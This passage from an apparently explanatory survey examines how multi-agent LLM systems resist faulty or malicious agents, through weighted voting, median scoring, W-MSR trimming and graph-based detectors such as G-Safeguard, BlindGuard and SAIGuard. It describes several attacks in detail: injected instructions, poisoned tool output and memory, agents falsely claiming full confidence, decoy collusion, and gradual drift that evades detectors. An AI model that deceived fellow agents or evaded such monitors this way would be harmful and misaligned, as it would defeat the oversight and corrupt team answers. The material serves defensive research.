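A model's weight is α times its share of the group's quality scores plus β times its share of the trust scores, where α and β add to 1. Suppose the leader has a weight of 0.30 and the followers have 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The answer passes if the leader and the two heaviest followers support it (0.75 in total), but not if only the leader, the heaviest follower and the lightest follower do (0.65). The leader recalculates the weights after each round from the followers' answers and votes, and a malicious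 leader could exploit this.

Fifteen volunteers rated ten models to set the initial quality weights. Qwen 2.5 received 0.206 and SparkDesk V4.0 received 0.027. The trust weights came from a random distribution instead of observed behavior. Five of the ten models voted, connected in a star network with the leader at the center. The simulations had no stated share of faulty agents.

WBFT reached decisions more often and faster than three older protocols. However, the paper measures security as the chance that the leader's answer gets enough votes, and a higher chance would also make a wrong answer more likely to pass. That chance rose when trust was more unequal, because a few heavily weighted models could decide the vote. This also makes the group more dependent on those models being honest. The 15 volunteers preferred WBFT's answers to those of a single model or of a group without the protocol,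 which is more direct evidence of quality, though the sample is small.

### DecentLLMs: choosing the best-scored answer

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, objects that a vote on one leader's answer can accept a mediocre answer when a better one exists, because the answer passes as long as enough voters have worse answers themselves. A series of faulty leaders can also delay the decision.

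DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents write answers independently, and every evaluator agent scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

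With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators score an answer 88, 84, 82, 0 and 0, the average is 50.8 but the median is 82, so the two zeros have little effect on the result.

The median protects each score better than it protects the ranking. In this example, seven evaluators, two of them faulty, score two answers.

| Answer | Five honest evaluators | Two faulty evaluators | Median |
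|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90, 85, 70, 60, 55 | 0, 0 | 60 |
| Wrong | 65, 70, 40, 20, 30 | 100, 100 | 65 |

Each honest evaluator scores the right answer higher, but the wrong answer wins. The honest scores vary so much that the faulty ones can push the wrong answer's median above the right answer's. Jo also warns that disagreement among honest evaluators makes the method more vulnerable.

Jo tested faulty evaluators in a setup where all evaluators exchanged scores with each other. Starting with eight honest evaluators, Jo added faulty ones that gave full marks to a malicious worker and zeros to everyone else. The system still chose a correct answer when six of 14 evaluators were faulty (43%), but it chose the malicious worker's answer when seven of 15 were faulty (47%), even though most evaluators were still honest. The test used only one question, and the malicious workers inserted advertisements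 and changed numbers at random, which honest evaluators could easily spot.

The same question shows how honest evaluators can share an error even when their models come from different companies. The eight evaluators ran on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. Six of them scored one wrong answer above one of the correct answers, and the other two scored them equally. The wrong answer finished fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones.

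On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. Jo did not run the voting systems, but assumed that each one's leader proposed a middling answer that would get just enough votes. The voting systems might have scored higher with real leaders that proposed better answers. The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, so it would have been useful to compare the results with one evaluator answering alone. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to decide regardless of how many agents were faulty, while the simulated time for the leader-based systems grew with each consecutive faulty leader.

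### CP-WBFT: votes weighted by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses each agent's confidence instead. Its method, CP-WBFT, measures confidence in one of two ways. In a prompt-level probe, the model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A hidden-level probe records the model's internal activations while it answers, averages them over the answer and compresses them to 256 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, converts those numbers into a confidence score.

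Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbor with higher confidence than its own. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.9 can therefore overrule six agents at 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of them faulty (85.7%), in six topologies. The table shows the agents' average accuracy, in percent, before and after the process in four of those topologies.

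| Topology | Stated confidence, math | Stated confidence, safety judgments | Hidden-level probe, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 70 → 90 | 26 → 30 | 14 → 100 |
| Star, honest hub | 61 → 100 | 21 → 43 | 14 → 100 |
| Chain | 70 → 81 | 31 → 31 | 14 → 43 |
| Star, faulty hub | 67 → 69 | 17 → 4 | 14 → 29 |

With the hidden-level probe, the group's chosen answer was always right, even where most agents stayed wrong. The share of agents that were right is consistent with the right answer spreading only from the honest agent to its direct neighbors. In a star with a faulty hub, the honest agent would convince only the hub, leaving two of seven agents (29%) right. In a chain, it would convince its two neighbors, leaving three of seven (43%) right.

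The "faulty" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, that tried to answer correctly. In the full mesh, seven agents averaged 70% on math before any defense, so the six faulty ones must have averaged at least 65%. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the strong model did well on them and the weak one did badly. The experiment shows that confidence can help find the better model in a group, but it provides little evidence about agents that lie.

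An agent that wants to mislead the group can state a confidence of 1. A developer who runs all the agents can avoid this by reading confidence from their activations, but an agent on another company's computer would have to report its own score.

### W-MSR: discarding extreme values

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, answer the objection by having the receiver calculate the confidence. They combine this with a rule for networks of sensors and robots called W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyzed in detail. Each member holds a number and expects at most F of its neighbors to be faulty. In every round it does the following:

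1. It collects its neighbors' numbers.
2. It discards the F largest of those above its own number, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F smallest of those below its own.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own number and the rest.

Suppose an agent estimates the dam's height at 30 meters, its neighbors report 12, 28, 31, 33 and 90, and at most one neighbor is faulty (F = 1). The agent discards the lowest and highest reports, 12 and 90. With equal weights, its new estimate is (30 + 28 + 31 + 33) / 4 = 30.5 meters. A plain average of all six numbers would be 37.3. At least one of the two discarded reports must have been honest.

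A faulty number can remain after the trimming, but it can't move the agent's own number outside the range of honest numbers. If a faulty number above the agent's own remains, the agent must have discarded F numbers at least as large. At most F − 1 of those came from other faulty neighbors, so at least one was honest, and the remaining faulty number is no larger than that honest one. The same argument applies to faulty numbers below the agent's own.

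Staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight members in two groups of four, where each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. If one group starts at 30, the other starts at 40, and F is 2, each member discards both numbers from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree even though no member is faulty.

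To rule this out, the network must be robust enough. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbors outside its own group. The eight-member network is only 2-robust, and each member can discard two outside numbers, which may be all it has. A full mesh of seven is 4-robust, so at least one member would still have an outside number after discarding three.

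### From numbers to text

Text answers have no largest or smallest value, so Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), scores each answer. An agent's model solves the problem again, compares the result with a neighbor's answer and rates that answer from 0 to 1. It rates the agent's own answer the same way. The agent then discards the lowest-scoring neighbors' answers, up to F of them, but only those that scored below its own. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises or keeps its own.

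For example, if F is 2, an agent that scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 discards the answers scored 0.2 and 0.4. Unlike W-MSR, SAC never discards the highest-scoring answers, because a high score is supposed to mean a good answer. A persuasive false answer with a score of 0.9 therefore stays and gets the most attention. A sender can no longer declare itself reliable, but it can still write something that the receiver's model scores highly.

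Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT when malicious agents always reported a confidence of 1. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak agents and one malicious agent. The researchers count the weak agents as faulty, so three of the seven agents (43%) were faulty, though only one was malicious. In the HMMT-25 test, all three faulty agents were malicious. The table gives results, in percent, for a full mesh after six rounds. The last two columns show how often the majority of the honest agents was right.

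| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents at the start (SAC runs) | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition math problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 | 47.2 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 10.0 | 93.3 |

A single false number was enough to make CP-WBFT fail, while SAC mostly preserved the strong agents' existing correct answers. The results were similar in two sparser topologies and in groups of nine with one malicious and two weak agents.

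SAC was not clearly better than a plain majority vote of the agents' first answers, though. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents started with the right answer to every question, so a vote among the seven agents would have scored 100%, compared with 93.3% after six rounds of SAC. SAC also needs one model call per agent at the start and two more in each round. For seven agents over six rounds, that is 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote.

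The attack was easy to resist when the receiver did the scoring. The malicious agents sent a weak model's answer to a different question rather than a plausible argument for a wrong answer, so a receiver that solved the problem had good reason to give the message a low score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent could reject its neighbors' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

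### Proofs and their assumptions

CP-WBFT has no theorem. Its result with six faulty agents out of seven is a measurement, so it doesn't refute the one-third limit, which covers the worst behavior faulty agents could choose. The other methods have some mathematical guarantee, but none of those guarantees ensures that the answer is true.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement | Honest receivers use the same value, and an honest sender's value prevails | Fewer than one-third faulty, or unforgeable signatures |
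| WBFT | Honest members record the same answer | At most f of 3f + 1 members faulty |
| DecentLLMs | Faulty evaluators have limited influence on each combined score | An honest majority of evaluators |
| W-MSR | Honest numbers stay in their starting range and converge | At most F faulty, in a sufficiently robust network |
| SAC | Every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as its lowest score for a reliable agent | At most F faulty neighbors, in an (F + 1)-robust network |

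WBFT's proof is based on the number of faulty agents, but the protocol weights their votes. If one of five voters holds 40% of the weight, the other four hold only 60% and can't reach two-thirds without it, so a single faulty agent could block every decision. The guarantee needs a limit on the faulty agents' combined weight, which the system can't ensure because it has to estimate which agents are trustworthy.

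For W-MSR, LeBlanc and colleagues prove exactly which networks guarantee agreement when at most F members are malicious and each sends the same number to all its neighbors. The condition is stronger than (F + 1)-robustness because malicious members may be the only links between two groups. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof by computer and found that it needed repair, because the main theorem was imprecisely worded and several steps were missing. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that informal reasoning about this type of algorithm is especially likely to lead to errors.

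The convergence proof doesn't carry over to SAC, because a language model rewriting an answer is not taking an average. Lee and colleagues prove that after every agent discards up to F neighbors, at least one agent's messages can still reach all the others, but their theorem doesn't require that agent to be honest. The guarantee about scores is also limited, because a receiver that wrongly believes the dam passed its inspection in 2024 may give its highest score to the agent that repeats the mistake.

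## Can the pattern of messages reveal which agent is faulty?

Most voting rules limit a faulty agent's influence on the result but leave the agent on the team. Graph methods try to identify the faulty agent and cut it off. They turn the conversation into a graph of agents and messages, then look for an agent whose messages don't fit with the rest, without looking up any facts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe an early detector of this kind. It runs after every round of discussion:

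1. A small text model turns each agent's messages into an embedding, and does the same for the messages sent over each link.
2. The system builds a graph in which the agents are points and their exchanges are links.
3. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it reads.
4. A scoring function turns the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. The system prunes each suspect before the next round. It removes only the outgoing links, so the suspect can still read what others write.

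The effect of pruning depends on the topology. The remaining agents in a full mesh can still exchange messages, but pruning an agent in the middle of a chain separates the agents after it from those before it. If the detector pruned the dam team's lead agent, the writer would receive no findings, true or false.

### A graph neural network with four agents

A graph neural network updates each point in a graph using the points linked to it. Suppose agents A, B, C and D discuss the dam inspection in a chain, where each exchanges messages with the agents next to it. In this example, each message's embedding is a single number that measures how strongly the message asserts that the inspection took place, although a real embedding has hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning. A very simple network could compare each agent's number with the average of its neighbors' numbers.

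| Agent | Own number | Neighbors' average | Difference | Chance of being compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.45 | Below 0.01 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The last column is 1 / (1 + e^−(8d − 4)), where d is the difference. This function, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. If the system flags every agent with a probability above 0.5 as suspect, it cuts the link from D to C.

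In a second pass, B combines the results that A and C had after the first pass, including their neighbor averages of 0.20 and 0.55. The mean of these is 0.375, which D's message has raised even though B never read it. Each further pass, or layer, adds information from agents one link further away.

G-Safeguard learns how to combine the numbers instead of following a fixed rule. In general form, each layer calculates

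hᵢ(new) = combine(hᵢ, aggregate of ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)),

where hᵢ is agent i's vector, j runs over the agents it reads, eᵢⱼ describes the messages exchanged over the link, and ψ merges a neighbor's vector with those messages. For training, Wang and colleagues generated conversations among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, attacked some of the agents and labeled which ones. Training then adjusted the network until those agents received high probabilities.

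In the example, the network has found only that D disagrees with C. The numbers would be the same if D were the one agent that had read a genuine engineers' report.

### Results by attack and topology

Wang and colleagues compromised agents by changing their instructions, putting malicious instructions in tool output, or inserting false entries into memory. Their attack success rate is the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, so it includes ordinary mistakes. The table averages their results for five models after three rounds. Each cell gives the percentage without G-Safeguard, then with it.

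| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, common sense questions | 47.5 → 29.3 | 48.4 → 30.8 | 55.3 → 30.3 | 53.9 → 29.4 |
| Instructions, general knowledge | 37.4 → 16.2 | 32.8 → 16.0 | 36.5 → 15.1 | 42.9 → 14.5 |
| Instructions, grade-school math | 11.0 → 8.0 | 10.5 → 7.2 | 9.8 → 7.0 | 10.2 → 7.1 |
| Tool output | 37.2 → 28.2 | 40.8 → 28.9 | 40.4 → 20.7 | 32.4 → 22.3 |
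| Memory | 31.2 → 18.4 | 31.4 → 15.2 | 35.5 → 17.8 | 29.7 → 16.4 |

On the common sense questions, about 26% of agents were wrong or malicious at the start. The defended teams ended near 30%, so G-Safeguard prevented most of the later spread. G-Safeguard helped little on the math problems because the attack hardly spread there.

Some failures don't show in the averages. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard made tool attacks worse in all four topologies. In the star, the share of misbehaving agents rose from 16.67% to 25.00% with the defense. With DeepSeek-V3, the defense made no difference to tool attacks in the chain and slightly increased the damage in the tree. Wang and colleagues don't explain these cases. The detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations, so it may have misclassified another model's responses to a suspicious tool and pruned honest agents whose objections would have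 restrained the others.

A detector trained on small teams worked in much larger ones. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight and used it without retraining on teams of 20 to 80. The largest improvement was in the team of 65, where 50.77% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds without the defense and 11.54% with it. In the other teams, the share was between 22% and 27% without the defense and at most 3.50% with it. The transfer is plausible because the detector applies the same calculation to every agent, regardless of team size.

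### Training without examples of attacks

G-Safeguard needs labeled examples of compromised agents. Real attacks are rare and disguised, so a developer may have no such examples, and the next attack may not resemble the ones in the training data. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the second problem in *BlindGuard* by training G-Safeguard on altered instructions and testing it on false memories.

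Their measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen compromised agent a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. G-Safeguard's AUC was 94% to 96% in the main test, with suitable labeled examples, but only 60% to 64% on the unfamiliar attack, depending on the topology.

BlindGuard trains only on conversations among honest agents and makes its own artificial anomalies:

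1. It turns each agent's response into an embedding.
2. It joins three vectors for each agent: the agent's own embedding, the average of its neighbors' embeddings and the average for the whole team. A small neural network compresses them into one.
3. During training, it picks some agents at random and corrupts their embeddings.
4. It trains the network to place honest agents close together and corrupted ones far from them.
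5. In use, it gives the highest suspicion scores to the agents that are least similar to the rest of the team, and prunes them.

The corrupted embedding is

x + α ‖x‖ u,

where x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction of length 1, and α sets the strength of the corruption. Miao and colleagues used an α of 0.8, so an embedding of length 5 moves by 4 in a random direction. Both very weak and very strong corruption made the detector worse. Weak corruption leaves too little difference to learn from, while strong corruption is too unlike anything that an attacker would write.

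On the unfamiliar memory attack, BlindGuard's AUC was 73% to 79%, clearly better than G-Safeguard's. G-Safeguard was still much better when trained on labeled examples of the attack it had to detect. A developer who knows which attack to expect should therefore train a detector on labeled examples of it, but BlindGuard is the safer choice for an unknown attack.

### Looking at single words

An embedding of a whole response can obscure the few words that suggest an agent is faulty. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which embeds both the whole response and each token. Two graph neural networks, one for the response embeddings and one for the token embeddings, add information from the agent's neighbors.

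XG-Guard then averages the agents' vectors to get the theme of the current conversation. An agent is suspicious if its response, or the individual tokens in it, are far from that theme. The final score is

sentence score + c × token score,

where c is the covariance of the two sets of scores, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. Suppose an agent has a sentence score of 1 and a token score of 2. If c is 0.6, the final score is 2.2. If the two levels disagree and c is −0.5, the final score is 0. This correction is important because a few strange words can shift the average that defines the theme. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two scores, the AUC for tool attacks in a tree fell from 99.56% to 48.27%. With no token scores at all, it was 90.67%.

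XG-Guard also trains without labeled attacks. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to separate that agent from the theme of a different conversation.

The table compares the three detectors on teams running on GPT-4o-mini. Each figure is the AUC, in percent, averaged over four topologies in Pan and colleagues' tests.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (labeled attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
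|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, common sense questions | 99.6 | 77.9 | 89.7 |
| Instructions, general knowledge | 99.0 | 83.2 | 93.2 |
| Instructions, grade-school math | 98.8 | 66.6 | 97.8 |
| Tool output | 99.4 | 85.8 | 99.2 |
| Memory, poisoned documents | 99.2 | 81.3 | 99.2 |
| Memory, common sense questions | 95.8 | 74.3 | 93.8 |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as G-Safeguard without needing labels. Pan and colleagues report AUCs of 87.11% and 89.78% for XG-Guard on common sense questions with altered instructions, although they also write that its AUC exceeds 90% in every setting.

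Even a good ranking needs a rule for how many agents to prune. In these tests, XG-Guard always labeled the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. BlindGuard's main tests used the same rule, and exactly three agents were compromised. In a real deployment, that number is unknown. If one agent were malicious, the rule would prune at least two honest agents, and if five were malicious, it would miss at least two.

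Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of faulty agents. The results were similar in some cases and worse in others. For memory attacks in a star network, 15.67% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with the threshold, compared with 9.33% when BlindGuard always pruned three agents and 27.00% without a defense.

### Following a conversation through time

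The detectors above judge a team mainly by its messages up to the current round. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents time in the graph itself. Each agent has a separate point for each round, and a link runs from a message in one round to the agents that read it in the next.

GUARDIAN compresses this graph and then tries to reconstruct it. Compression keeps common patterns more easily than rare ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an agent is unusual. The training loss has two parts:

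reconstruction loss = α × error in the messages + (1 − α) × error in the links.

An additional term rewards the network for discarding detail that doesn't help predict the outcome. GUARDIAN keeps training as the discussion continues. After each round, it removes the agent with the highest score, until the remaining agents agree.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about 35 marbles, in which the right number of red ones is 8. In the first round, two of four agents answered 8, one answered 6 and a malicious agent answered about 5.95. GUARDIAN removed the malicious agent. The agent that had answered 6 repeated its honest mistake in the second round, so GUARDIAN removed it too, just as it had removed the malicious one. The remaining two agreed on 8.

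The next table gives the range of results across four question sets for teams of four GPT-3.5-turbo agents. The detection rate measures how often the agent removed in each round was anomalous, with more weight on early rounds. The last column gives the share of removals in which the removed agent was correct.

| Source of errors | Detection rate | Removals of correct agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own mistakes | 67–92% | 13–27% |
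| One malicious agent | 72–93% | 8–22% |
| Messages altered on the way | 71–95% | 18–31% |

GUARDIAN's procedure probably causes some wrong removals. Once the malicious agent is removed, any remaining disagreement leads GUARDIAN to remove another agent. Zhou and colleagues argue that the harm is small because other agents have the same information. That is reasonable for a team answering a shared question, but not for the dam team, where a search agent may be the only one that has read a document.

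Using earlier rounds also did not consistently improve GUARDIAN's accuracy. A simpler version looks only at the current round. On competition math without an attacker, the full version was more accurate than the simpler one with three agents (55.1% versus 50.2%) but less accurate with seven (45.5% versus 53.2%).

### Stopping a message before anyone reads it

All these detectors act only after an agent has written something suspicious, and by then others may have read it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already accepted the attack by the time G-Safeguard identifies its source. Pruning can't recover a secret that an agent has already sent to an outsider, and a false claim may remain in the agents that repeated it.

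Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, respond by estimating a message's effect before delivering it:

1. SAIGuard represents every agent by its role, memory, tools and past messages.
2. It adds the new message to the intended recipient in a simulated copy of the graph.
3. A graph neural network spreads the effect through the copy, with one layer for each round of communication. The agents' language models don't run.
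4. A second network, trained on honest conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team.
5. If any reconstruction error exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard blocks a message that came from outside. If the message came from another agent, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

The threshold comes from errors on honest conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × median distance from the median.

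Suppose five honest conversations have errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6. The median error is 1.0. The distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, and their median is 0.1. The threshold is therefore about 1.44. One odd conversation can't raise the threshold much, but the honest conversation with an error of 1.6 would trigger a false alarm.

Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with the earlier detectors in teams of eight, with three attacks per team. They measured the remaining risk by the attack success rate, which the table gives as an average over four topologies.

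| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions | 19.26 | 9.38 | 12.50 | 9.06 | 8.49 |
| Tool output | 54.06 | 18.09 | 28.10 | 17.51 | 9.62 |
| Poisoned memory | 51.16 | 39.65 | 39.77 | 38.99 | 3.36 |
| Altered messages | 13.99 | 2.32 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

SAIGuard's advantage over the older detectors is greatest for poisoned memory. If the measure counts the attacked agents, three out of eight would give 37.5% even with no further spread, so the older detectors may have stopped nearly all of it. SAIGuard can score below that because it keeps the false entry from reaching the first agent.

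Most of the benefit may come from inspecting messages before delivery, which a simpler detector could also do, rather than from the simulation. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation, the F1 score for recognizing dangerous messages (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) fell only from 98.68% to 95.95%.

Asking the sender to write a message again also assumes that the sender is honest and that someone altered the message in transit. A malicious agent could repeat the lie in different words. The search agent that misread the notice would probably repeat its mistake, since it would still be relying on the same notice.

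### When normal behavior changes

A detector trained on honest conversations may raise false alarms when the team gets a new tool or a new kind of task. If the town added an agent that reads satellite images, its messages would be unlike anything in the training data.

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating the detector during use. The description of normal behavior changes slowly, while a group of classifiers learns quickly from new attacks. Like SecureCollaRAG's reliability scores for document sources, the center of normal behavior is a moving average, with weight α on the latest conversation.

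If α is 0.05 and normal behavior jumps from 0 to 1, the center reaches 0.40 after ten rounds and 0.92 after fifty. A faster update would produce fewer false alarms after a legitimate change, but would also let an attacker more quickly redefine what counts as normal. A patient attacker can defeat even the slow update by changing its messages gradually, if they pass as normal throughout. OpenEvoShield also sets its boundary to contain 95% of past normal conversations, so other evidence has to keep the remaining 5% from becoming false alarms.

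Zhang and colleagues tested this over 100 rounds. The first 30 were stable. In the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behavior also shifted, and the last 30 introduced entirely new kinds of attack. The researchers report that OpenEvoShield detected most of the unfamiliar attacks with few false alarms. However, the classifiers learn from the correct label for each round, so during live work somebody would have to supply the labels that BlindGuard was meant to make unnecessary.

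### Agents that collude or imitate

Miao and colleagues tested a form of collusion in which one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to attract attention while the other compromised agents stayed subtle. After three rounds in a star network, 17.3% of agents misbehaved with BlindGuard and 20.0% with G-Safeguard, compared with 35.7% without a defense. BlindGuard also did slightly better than G-Safeguard in the chain and random networks.

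However, the decoy was a weak strategy against BlindGuard, which could prune three agents. The decoy was one of the three attackers, so pruning it still left room to prune the other two. A decoy would be more useful if the system could prune only one agent.

BlindGuard compares each agent with the whole team, so a larger group of colluders can exploit the score itself. Suppose that in a team of eight, honest agents' vectors have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, colluders' vectors are identical, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.5. The averages below include each agent's similarity with itself, which is 1.

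| Colluders out of eight | Honest agent's average similarity | Colluder's average similarity | Who looks more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.76 | 0.69 | Colluders |
| Four | 0.71 | 0.75 | Honest agents |

Four colluders are enough to make the honest agents look like outliers, because honest agents vary more in what they write. Even without collusion, if half the team has adopted a false claim and repeats it in similar words, the detector may flag the agents that still have it right. This is another reason detection has to come early.

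Attackers can also imitate normal text. Miao and colleagues told compromised agents to copy the reasoning style of a correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard detected these agents with an AUC of 76% to 84%, compared with 75% to 86% for ordinary attackers on the same questions. This simple form of imitation helped the attackers little because they still had to defend a different answer from everyone else's on a multiple-choice question, which is hard to hide.

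### False statements and unusual ones

Their training suggests these detectors recognize unusual text more than falsehood. G-Safeguard's labels mark attacked agents. BlindGuard's artificial anomalies are random changes to embeddings, which make a response different but not specifically false. XG-Guard learns to separate an agent from the theme of another conversation, which mainly trains it to detect off-topic agents.

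Miao and colleagues removed BlindGuard's trained network and compared only the embeddings of the agents' responses. On common sense questions with altered instructions, the AUC was still 66% to 78%, and with random links it was slightly higher than with the trained network. Much of the signal is therefore dissimilarity between texts. Pan and colleagues examined which words XG-Guard marked as suspicious, and these included "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". Both phrases suggest manipulation or theft, but the first could also accompany a true claim. XG-Guard sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too.

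BlindGuard's mistakes are more direct evidence. Miao and colleagues examined its errors on a question about the probability that a student would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible complications, such as a substitute teacher who might still collect the work. It also flagged honest agents that calculated the answer in an unusual format or made an extra assumption.

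Looking for unusual answers can still work if most agents are right and the others make independent mistakes, as in the marble puzzle. GUARDIAN raised accuracy on competition math from 34.6% to 56.2% when no attacker was present. Like voting, this approach fails when most agents share a mistake.

A test could distinguish the two kinds of detector by varying truth and wording separately.

| Message | Wording like the other agents' | Unusual wording |
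|---|---|---|
| True | Neither detector flags it | Only a detector of unusual text flags it |
| False | Only a detector of falsehood flags it | Both flag it |

Attack benchmarks tend to compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, and both detectors give the same results in those two cells. For example, Zhou and colleagues told their malicious agents to use sophisticated reasoning and authoritative language, so a detector could learn the style instead of the error. The homework question gives examples from the other two cells, but it is only one question.

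A fuller test would take real conversations and change one fact at a time without altering the style, then change only the style. In the dam team's conversation, it could replace "engineers canceled the 2024 inspection" with "engineers completed the 2024 inspection". An agent could write either sentence in the same tone, so a detector would need the council minutes to identify the false one.

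## When does a defense silence an agent that is right?

Suppose four of the dam team's five agents believe that engineers inspected the dam in 2024. The fifth, a search agent, has read the council minutes and reports that the engineers canceled the inspection. It is a correct dissenter, an agent that is right while most of the others are wrong, but several defenses would treat it as faulty.

An anomaly detector that compares the agents' messages flags the search agent's message because it differs most from the rest. A majority vote rejects the search agent's answer by four to one. A trust score based on agreement falls whenever an agent disagrees with the group. If the score is the share of an agent's answers that match the majority, and the majority is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an agent that is always right scores 0.80 and one that copies the majority scores 1.00. These mistakes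 can reinforce each other, because once the system removes the search agent, the other four agree completely and their claim looks better supported.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false positive is an honest agent that a detector flags. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false positives if few agents are compromised. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of honest agents. It would flag 80 compromised agents and 990 honest ones.

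| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 80 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 990 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged agents, about 7.5%, are compromised. A system that prunes every flagged agent would remove about 12 honest agents for each compromised one. In general, the share of flagged agents that are compromised is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of all agents that are compromised, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest agents that it flags. If three agents out of eight are compromised, as in many tests of graph detectors, the same detector is right about 83% of the agents it flags. Its results in such a test would therefore say little about its alarms in a system that attackers rarely enter.

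*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the graph detectors G-Safeguard and BlindGuard flag honest agents. It also tested the researchers' own detector, AcMAS, which compares an agent's internal activations with the average from normal runs. The compromised agents had received false information in the same format and style as ordinary questions. Some teams worked in rounds, while in asynchronous teams each agent started whenever its next task was ready. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the measured rates on common-sense questions.

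| Detector | Compromised agents caught | Honest agents flagged | Right alarms if 1% are compromised | Right alarms if 3 of 8 are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, rounds | 95% | 4% | 19% | 93% |
| G-Safeguard, rounds | 82% | 20% | 4% | 71% |
| BlindGuard, rounds | 63% | 30% | 2% | 56% |
| G-Safeguard, asynchronous | 55% | 45% | 1% | 42% |
| BlindGuard, asynchronous | 42% | 52% | 1% | 33% |

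Xu and colleagues had an interest in making AcMAS look good, and the graph detectors' results varied widely between runs. But even at AcMAS's error rates, about four out of five flagged agents would be honest if only 1% of agents were compromised. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a sensitivity test, a lower threshold made AcMAS flag 12% of honest agents, and a higher one made it miss 15% of compromised agents.

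### Accuracy when nobody attacks

False positives don't necessarily make a team's answers worse. Miao and colleagues ran G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on teams with no compromised agents, using two sets of common sense questions and four topologies. The table gives the range of accuracy across the topologies.

| Questions | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set used for altered instructions | 90.0% | 88.3–91.7% | 88.3–90.0% |
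| Set used for false memories | 100% | 98.3–100% | 100% |

The percentages fit a test of 60 questions per set, which would put every result within one question of the undefended team's. If BlindGuard kept its usual rule of pruning three agents, it removed three honest agents every time with almost no effect on accuracy.

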